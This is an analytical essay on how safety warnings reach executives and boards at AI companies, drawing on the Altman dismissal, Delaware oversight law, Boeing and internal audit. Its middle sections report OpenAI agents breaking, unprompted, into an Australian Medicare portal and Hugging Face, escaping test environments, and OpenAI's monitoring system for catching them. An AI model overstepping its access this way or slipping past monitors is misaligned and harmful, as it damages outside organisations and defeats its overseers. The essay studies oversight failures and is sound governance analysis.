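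In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board, in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, although he said he had thought he knew at the time.

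Another accusation had passed through at least three people by the time the directors read it. Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he checked it only with her. He suggested in the memo that readers talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

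Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo are a single source on the dispute about the safety board, though they are easy to count as two. Counting them twice would overstate the evidence, as it could for officials who met the same defector's claims in several intelligence briefings. Sutskever told the lawyers that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

He was not a neutral collector either, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. Republic World reported that he spent that year gathering evidence, but in the deposition he described only considering the idea during that time and writing the memo after the directors asked for it.

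Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. These precautions were understandable, but they also cut the directors off from information, because they could not ask Altman for his side or ask staff for their views without revealing the plan. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but hundreds of them signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever signed it too, later explaining that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

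The directors accused Altman of keeping things from them, then dismissed him without knowing how his staff would react. Their reaction would decide whether the dismissal lasted. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### The replies, the review and the verdict

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, saying under oath on May 12, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk, who runs a rival AI company, was acting out of sour grapes (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

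Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Lawyers on each side asked the questions that helped their clients, so the trial also produced a selective account of the facts.

After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. When Toner gave her podcast interview, OpenAI replied that, according to the review, the old board had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of its products. Nor had it acted over the speed of development, the company's finances or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

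This is compatible with Toner's video testimony for the trial, in which she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust his reports, even if they do not think any product is dangerous. The conclusion OpenAI quoted also lists statements to investors, customers and partners, but not statements to the board, which are the ones in dispute.

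Toner also cast some doubt on the value of the safety board's approval. She described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live blog of the trial. If the early reviews were poor, the directors might have learned little from them about whether a model was safe.

In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors could find against him on that issue whether or not they believed Murati.

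| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch | Toner and Zilis | Toner's podcast claim is unsworn, Zilis's testimony is sworn |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Unsworn allegation |
| The India deployment was a red flag for the board | TechCrunch | News report |
| Altman misreported legal advice about the safety board | Murati | Sworn, from her own conversations |
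| Altman lied to Murati about that advice | Sutskever | Sworn, but he heard it from Murati |
| Directors received a memo accusing Altman of lying | Sutskever | A document, which he confirmed under oath |
| Altman is honest | Altman | Sworn |

### From a Medicare portal to the prime minister

The record of a break-in at an Australian government website is much more reliable, because officials wrote most of it at the time. In November 2026 the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at a senator's request, and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, arranged them into a timeline.

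OpenAI had given an internal *agent*, an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, the job of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, between about 4 and 5 am on June 19, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, without being asked to, and retrieved public and non-public data. Some reports give the date as June 18, which it still was in California.

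| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

The whole journey took 92 days, and for the first 83 no Australian official knew anything.

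The delays have different causes. OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Nobody could report it until somebody looked at the right run, so most of the first 54 days were a failure of monitoring. The next 29 were an omission, because people at OpenAI knew about the break-in and the agency that had to repair the portal did not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says that the company learned of the break-in in August, so this second delay may have lasted up to 40 days.

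The email arrived at 2:42 am on September 10, in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia found it almost 36 hours later in their daily check. They began testing the claim on Monday, September 14, confirmed it the next day, and took the portal offline at 6 pm. Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, heard about it on September 17, and her office told the prime minister's office two days later. Five days from email to closure, including a weekend, is not scandalous, because Services Australia needed time to check that the message was genuine.

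### How the break-in became "low impact"

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". The message was accurate and fairly detailed, explaining that a model had found a way to run commands on the server, had read parts of internal files, and had created a small test file. But it went to an inbox for outsiders' reports of security flaws, where staff may treat each message as a technical fault to confirm and repair. They could do that well without asking what OpenAI's model had been doing on the server.

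Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low" on September 15. The following day, its executives decided that Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, would tell the minister's office during a "regular catchup". When he did, Gallagher asked for an "urgent formal meeting". A written submission on September 18 still called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications, but warned of media interest.

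The rating was reasonable as a measure of damage. The agency had found no evidence that anyone's personal records were exposed, and according to AP, deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". But he also described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's computer systems. A rating based on damage does not reflect this, so it is almost no use to people who oversee AI, although it shows those who repair websites how much work they have. NASA's managers similarly treated the foam strike on Columbia as a matter for repairs between flights.

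The label also helped determine who was told about the incident. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier that year, but Services Australia had not contacted it by September 19, when one of Gallagher's staff asked about it. McDonald replied that the initial work had been to check and contain the incident, and that he was happy to involve the institute the next week. The staff member suggested sending it something on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute was told the same day. Expecting that question seems to have done more than the rating system to get the institute informed.

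Officials also wanted some control over what the public heard. McDonald wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, two weeks after the email, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way.

### Kwon's explanation

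On October 6 Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had delayed contacting anyone affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". According to Information Age, he told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, and to make sure several parts of government heard.

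Waiting for more facts makes sense before a decision that would do serious harm if wrong, but a mistaken warning only wastes some of an agency's time. Suppose a month's silence about a real break-in does, on average, 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. OpenAI should then send the warning whenever the chance that the break-in is real exceeds 2%. Its security team had already documented the incident by August 12, so the chance was surely far higher. The team could have sent a two-line message that day and the details later.

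An earlier email from OpenAI would probably have led Services Australia to close the portal sooner. The agency closed it within hours of confirming the problem, but by then the portal had stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, with a flaw that any attacker could have used. If OpenAI had written on August 12 and the agency had responded at the same speed, the portal would have closed around August 17, 29 days earlier. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

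The portal had been offline for four days when the prime minister's staff learned of the break-in, so telling them sooner would have mattered less for the portal than for policy. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it is considering whether to make companies report such incidents.

### Who discovered the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because of a later, more public one. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until July 20, four days after the disclosure, according to the technical report it published in August.

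Nobody inside OpenAI had that news before July 20, so no one there could have reported it to the executives. Employees had, however, told the executives that the monitoring of new models was inadequate.

The June failure looks worse because the agent broke into the Medicare portal 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, its executives would have known that one of their agents had attacked an outside organisation's computers without being told to, and they would have had three weeks to tighten the tests. They might still have changed nothing, since they had already set aside the employees' warnings, but a break-in at a government agency is much harder to dismiss than a general complaint about monitoring.

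OpenAI then searched for other incidents. By October it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents had acted in unintended ways, and had confirmed that agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. The review went back to tests from November 2025 and was costing more than $500,000 a day. The Medicare portal incident was therefore one of many that OpenAI had missed at the time, and it is the best documented mainly because a senator asked for the emails.

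### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, the company's models had also breached three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest breach came three to four months before the public disclosure. Without knowing when Anthropic's staff first noticed, nobody can say how much of that delay was slow detection and how much was slow reporting. The Australian emails make that distinction possible for OpenAI.

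Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the authorities of any such case "within a matter of days, or sooner". The search is evidence, though only Anthropic knows how thorough it was. The promise to notify can't be tested until a case occurs.

The public record on Google and Meta is even thinner, but this isn't evidence that their executives are better informed or that the companies are hiding more. The details about OpenAI emerged because a lawsuit put its former executives under oath and a senator obtained a government's emails. Both happened to concern OpenAI. Where reporting an incident is voluntary, a company that searches its logs and tells the victims will also look worse than one that never searches.

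### What legislators heard

In 2023 a US senator asked OpenAI for a list of the tests it used to detect dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Sam Altman's Senate Questions for the Record* (2023) shows that the company sent the GPT-4 System Card, which it had already published, and pointed to the relevant pages. This answered the question directly, but a list of tests doesn't show whether anyone can skip them. Five months later, OpenAI's directors fired Altman after receiving a memo that concerned, among other things, whether a model could skip the company's safety review.

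Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled a more general answer. At a September 2024 hearing (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), he said Altman had assured him in his office that there would be "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails". (Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses.) Blumenthal had no way to test that assurance, and he said at the hearing that he feared Congress would act too late, as it had with social media.

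In October 2026, OpenAI gave British MPs its conclusions about a model without the evidence behind them. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told them that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and it does show that the company was willing to hold back a model. But an MP who does not know the test results or what OpenAI counted as "enough" cannot tell whether it stopped a dangerous model or one that narrowly missed a strict target.

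The choice of witness can also limit what legislators learn. Altman declined to appear in Australia and sent Kwon, who at least had the authority to explain the delay. In New York, city councillors asked Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, about researchers the company had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision. Although her answer was honest, the councillors learned almost nothing about the firings from it.

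At the same hearing, Dwyer came close to naming a decision threshold, which AI companies rarely do. When asked for the probability of catastrophe, she said she did not know it, and that it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". This puts her threshold below 1%. A company that does not know the risk cannot tell the public that it is below that threshold, so the number does matter.

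## Reporting lines to executives and the board

Mira Murati could check what Sam Altman had told her by asking Jason Kwon, but most warnings can reach decision-makers only through a single *reporting line*, the fixed route by which a person or team reports to a superior, a committee or the board. Every manager on that line can stop a warning.

### What a second route adds

Suppose a tester's warning must pass through four managers to reach the chief executive, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. The probability that it arrives is

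0.8⁴ = 0.41

If a warning must pass through four managers, and each independently passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, only 41% of warnings reach the end of the chain. If the company adds a second, independent chain of the same length, both chains lose the warning 0.59 × 0.59 = 35% of the time, so at least one copy arrives 65% of the time. Removing two managers from the original chain would do almost as well, with 64% of warnings arriving.

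Adding a direct line from the tester to the chief executive makes the warning much more likely to arrive. If the direct line works 80% of the time and the chain fails 59% of the time, both fail 0.59 × 0.2 = 12% of the time, so the warning arrives 88% of the time.

All this assumes that the two routes fail independently, which is false when the same executive controls pay and promotions in both. Suppose half of all warnings concern something he wants left alone, such as a launch date, and nobody in either line will pass those on. The other half get through each chain 82% of the time, so one chain still delivers 41% of all warnings. A second chain now adds very little, and so does a direct line that carries 80% of the warnings he doesn't mind and none of the others.

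| Routes | Warnings that arrive if the routes are independent | Warnings that arrive if one executive controls careers in both |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of four managers | 41% | 41% |
| Two chains | 65% | 48% |
| One chain and a direct line | 88% | 48% |

The warnings that never reach an executive are the ones most likely to threaten a launch. A second reporting line is therefore much more useful if it leads to someone the executive cannot promote or dismiss, which in most companies means the board.

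A direct line also carries false alarms that the four managers would have filtered out. These false alarms are a reason to check each warning before halting anything, but a poor reason to do without the line.

### What the law expects of directors

Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent) and OpenAI's business arm are all Delaware corporations. Delaware courts have held since the 1990s that directors must try to set up a reporting system.

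The first of three important cases, *In re Caremark* (1996), concerned a health-care company that had pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million, after investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, because he thought the claim against them was weak. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and he said such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

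Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors can breach the duty either by failing to set up any reporting system or by setting one up and consciously ignoring its reports.

For more than 20 years, courts nearly always dismissed such cases by shareholders at the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a case could proceed beyond it. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination and poor sanitation, but the board minutes recorded only favourable news about food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report bad results.

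Blue Bell replied that it had complied with food safety regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the directors, but the Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and said that directors needed their own way of monitoring it. Because the minutes didn't mention the problems, the court inferred that the directors had not discussed them. That inference, which also follows from disclosure theory, gives boards a reason to record what they hear.

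A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty to executives, who must report serious warning signs upwards.

The law still requires little of directors. Those who hear a quarterly safety presentation have probably made a good-faith attempt at oversight, even if managers understated the risks on every slide. Most lawsuits over failed oversight end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely decide whether the directors failed.

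### Boeing and the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

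People at Boeing knew about parts of this danger years earlier. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked in an email whether MCAS made the aircraft vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

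Different offices of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), received different information. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to operate at low speed. It told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly, but not the group that decided on pilot training. That group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

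Boeing's directors heard even less. Shareholders obtained internal documents and sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main part of the case proceed. A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so her decision describes well-documented allegations that had not been tested at trial.

| Subject | What the board received | What it did not receive |
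|---|---|---|
| Safety before the crashes | Occasional remarks in managers' business updates | Regular reports on aircraft safety |
| Employees' concerns | Nothing as a matter of routine | Safety complaints and whistleblower reports |
| The Lion Air crash | Assurances from the chief executive that the aircraft was safe | An independent account of the danger |

The audit committee of Boeing's board was responsible for risk, but it dealt mainly with financial risk. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

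A better reporting line might not have grounded the MAX. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, relying on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. Directors who saw the same estimate might have deferred to the regulator. The better opportunity came earlier, when Boeing could have changed the design to use both sensors without grounding a fleet. A board that regularly asked about single points of failure would have had several years to learn that the system relied on one sensor.

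In 2021 Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The board had created a permanent aerospace safety committee in 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The committee therefore did not stop every serious lapse, though nobody can know how many others it prevented.

### The formal lines at three AI companies

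Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published descriptions of how safety information reaches the people who decide.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | What the board or another overseer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff, in a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy in force until February 2026 | Risk Reports that need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and regular briefings for the Trust |
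| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he names | Regular reports on technical assessments for the board's safety committee, and periodic briefings for the full board |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with internal and external experts | The Launch Review forum | A council that includes Alphabet directors |

Anthropic's current policy requires Risk Reports to give the company's reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This should reduce uncertainty absorption, because readers can question the argument as well as the conclusion. According to Anthropic's change log, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. If its briefings give it a reason to request a review, the Trust can get a second opinion that managers do not control.

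OpenAI has changed its reporting line to the board. When OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee, the four directors leading it included Sam Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the company later that year made it an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with safety and security staff, and reports on models before and after release. The contact with staff could be the most useful part, because it lets directors compare a summary with what the people who did the work tell them.

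OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is part of management. In 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group and the group's leaders would serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh views, but it also means that a leader who displeases the chief executive will soon need another job at the company he runs.

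Under OpenAI's governance framework from May 2026, another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks for the purposes of EU rules. That board and the parent company's safety committee must both see material changes to the framework, and OpenAI must publish the reasons for the changes within 30 days. For each model, OpenAI must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. This requirement is close to the reasoned rejection of a warning described earlier. But a parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board may not be very independent.

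Google DeepMind divides risk oversight among several groups. According to its *Responsibility & Safety*, a council co-chaired by the chief operating officer and a vice-president for responsibility compares projects with the company's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses the risks of highly capable AI and recommends precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Launch Review forum approves model releases, and senior managers and Alphabet directors sit on an AGI Futures Council (Google, 2026).

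Having directors on the council shortens the reporting line, but the directors also hear the managers' views in the same room, and Prendergast's yes-men could easily guess which answer was welcome. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows an "appropriate governance function" to waive a full assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

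A tester who thinks the decision is wrong has none of the powers in the table. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision and Anthropic's Trust can request a review, but someone first has to tell them about the problem. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns offers one possible route. According to AIWI, a group that assesses AI companies' whistleblowing policies, experts and senior leaders review safety concerns under that policy, and the board's safety committee "potentially" does too. A tester can't rely on this route to reach the board, because someone else may decide not to involve the committee.

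### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' published safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The governance criteria covered decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. The median company scored 20% on them. A company that matched the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was larger than in any other part of the assessment. Companies apparently know how to write such rules, since at least one has usually done so.

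The median score among the 12 companies for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% because they mentioned a similar role but gave little detail. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

A zero means that a company's framework gives auditors no stated part in AI safety. The company may still have auditors, as most large listed companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, and that they measured the presence of commitments, not their quality. The scores describe late 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published new rules since then.

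### Internal audit and the three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, recommends dividing responsibility for risk among three groups, which it calls the *three lines*. At an AI company they could work as follows.

1. The team that builds the model manages the risks it creates.
2. A separate safety or risk team sets the rules, provides expertise and challenges the builders.
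3. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups do what they claim, and report to the board.

The third group provides *assurance*, an evidence-backed statement that the controls work. Its head, the chief audit executive, normally reports to the chief executive on daily matters, but the board approves the audit plan and should have a say in their appointment and pay. This arrangement is meant to give the group the independence that the second route in the earlier example lacked.

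Auditors could test for omission and filtering directly by picking findings at random from the test logs and tracing each one to the report that the chief executive or the board received. If managers drop 20% of findings, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one dropped finding. If they drop only 5%, the chance is 64%, and a sample of 60 raises it to 95%. The auditors can do this without judging whether the model is safe. But they can only trace what somebody wrote down, so a company whose staff avoid putting worries in writing could pass.

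Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance (such as escalation and board oversight). They argue that outside evaluators mostly test particular models and safeguards, and that there is little evidence that anyone checks the whole organisation. Few outsiders can check how a company uses a model internally before release, yet the models that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026 did so during internal work.

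Cost is the most obvious objection. Model audits need specialist staff, secure equipment and repeated tests, and can delay a release. They also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year could release three between audits. Governance audits are cheaper, and they stay valid for longer because reporting lines change less often than models. The tracing exercise is therefore a sensible place to start.

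Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and the companies already employ many of those who do. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company could bring in outside specialists, with access to sensitive material in stages or in secure rooms. More outsiders mean a greater risk of leaks, so companies worried about espionage would have to weigh that risk against the expertise they gain.

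Capture worries me more than either, because auditors who work alongside managers for years can come to share the managers' view of what is normal. Wells Fargo, an American bank, had risk managers and internal auditors while its employees opened accounts that customers had never requested. A 2017 report by the bank's independent directors found that the auditors generally considered the controls effective and did not look for the root cause. In 2015 managers told a board committee of 230 dismissals over such practices but did not give the total for the whole bank. Directors learned only in 2016 that the total was about 5,300 over several years.

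Wells Fargo shows that a company can have all three lines of defense and still fail, even in a heavily regulated industry. This doesn't mean internal audit is useless, since nobody writes reports about the scandals auditors prevent. Independence would probably be even harder to achieve at an AI company that is only a few years old and run by a powerful founder.

### The EU code and the White House accord

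The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its eighth commitment covers who is responsible for severe risks. As Gomez and colleagues explain, a company that signs must assign and document responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose internal auditors, outside auditors or some other arrangement for these checks.

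On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in which, AP reported, they agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which would give the overseers a source of information besides management. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

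The main difference between the EU code and the White House accord is that a signatory that ignores the code must find another way to satisfy the AI Act, while one that ignores the accord risks embarrassment. Under either document, a company could fill the required role with somebody who depends on the chief executive, so directors should ask who can dismiss the auditor before they ask what the auditor found.

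### Warnings that move by themselves

A manager who has to choose whether to forward a warning can stop it by doing nothing. An automatic rule can make forwarding the default. Suppose each warning moves up a level after 48 hours unless the manager blocks it and records a reason. If each of four managers blocks 5% of the warnings they receive, 0.95⁴ = 81% of warnings reach the top, about twice as many as in the original chain, and investigators can later read why the others were blocked.

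Such a rule needs a trigger that people can observe, a time limit, a named recipient and a default if nobody acts. If any of these is missing, managers regain discretion. For example, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company must carry out an assessment and prepare a response plan. But if the company considers the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That can be reasonable when a test was too sensitive, but a team under pressure would also want to do it.

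On September 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced time limits for telling the public about *misalignment*, which it defines as behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety rules. Any employee can report a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

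| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, perhaps requiring the company to notify outsiders | None |

The short deadlines apply to the simplest cases. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified for them, since OpenAI had to notify an outside agency. Under these rules, a manager who wants more time also has an incentive to call a case complex.

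OpenAI's disclosure framework followed a dispute over how to classify one episode. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site and chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The company published six cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025, and said they did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents. Publishing them was an improvement on keeping such cases private, but OpenAI employees still choose which cases to publish.

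The EU code gives companies less discretion over reporting breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the code, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI reported the Medicare break-in in Australia on September 10. A similar limit there would have required it to report by August 17, five days after its security team documented the break-in. A company can still dispute whether a breach was serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also warns that the EU rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack.

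### An alarm tested on an old attack

Software can start the reporting process before an employee notices a problem. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described an expanded system for monitoring its models. Simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model then reviews the flagged conversation, and AI investigators examine the full record before the system alerts a person. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the system also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors did not flag, in case they miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

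To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today reported that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

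The result deserves some credit, because the company's misalignment monitors had not been running in the original tests. But OpenAI carried out the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent check has appeared. OpenAI's engineers also knew what the attack looked like when they improved the system, so a fairer test would use attacks they had never seen. The replay also relied on a recording, and a live model that noticed the monitoring might behave differently.

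The replay also leaves out the people who receive the alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack, that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27. Some of the information therefore reached people at OpenAI in time, but nobody stopped the evaluation in response. An alert that comes 30 hours early helps only if the person who receives it can halt a run without asking the manager whose deadline depends on that run.

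Better evidence comes from a real escape in September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company responded by pausing its most advanced training for 11 days, according to The Tribune. But this is a single case, described by the company, and it happened two months after a public disaster had made everyone there unusually attentive.

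Outsiders would also need to know how often the system raises false alarms. If it reviewed a million harmless sessions and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 alerts to check and might learn to ignore them. OpenAI could make the claim much easier to judge by publishing the number of alerts, the share that proved correct, and how long it took someone to stop each run.

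## Confidential reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns

A tester whose manager drops his finding from a report can send it again, but usually only to the same manager. He needs a channel outside the chain of command that receives his concern, protects him, gets the concern to someone who can act on it, and informs him of the outcome.

A channel that does only some of these can still fail. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing found people to receive their requests, but all three requests lapsed with the same manager. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reached top executives, but by their account were told only that the tests had to go ahead. Feedback also helps correct mistakes. If the tester hears that engineers have fixed the March version of the model, he can reply that the flaw is in the April version.

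### Confidential or anonymous?

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and protects the name, while nobody knows who sent an anonymous one. Anonymity protects the sender better because the recipient has no name to leak, but she may also be unable to ask him what he meant.

Suppose 100 employees each know of a different danger. With a confidential channel, 40 report it, and after some follow-up questions 36 reports are clear enough to act on. With an anonymous channel, 60 report it, but half leave out something essential, so only 30 reports are usable. If staff distrust the recipient and only 20 would give their names, the confidential channel yields about 18 usable reports, and the anonymous one is better. A company can offer both. Some hotline software also lets the recipient exchange messages with an anonymous sender, which can recover some of the missing information.

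Anonymity protects people much less in a small group. Suppose four employees know about a flaw, and one of them has already complained about it in a meeting. If she is ten times as likely as each of the others to file a report, her manager can be about 77% sure (10/13) that an anonymous report came from her.

### How American aviation collects reports

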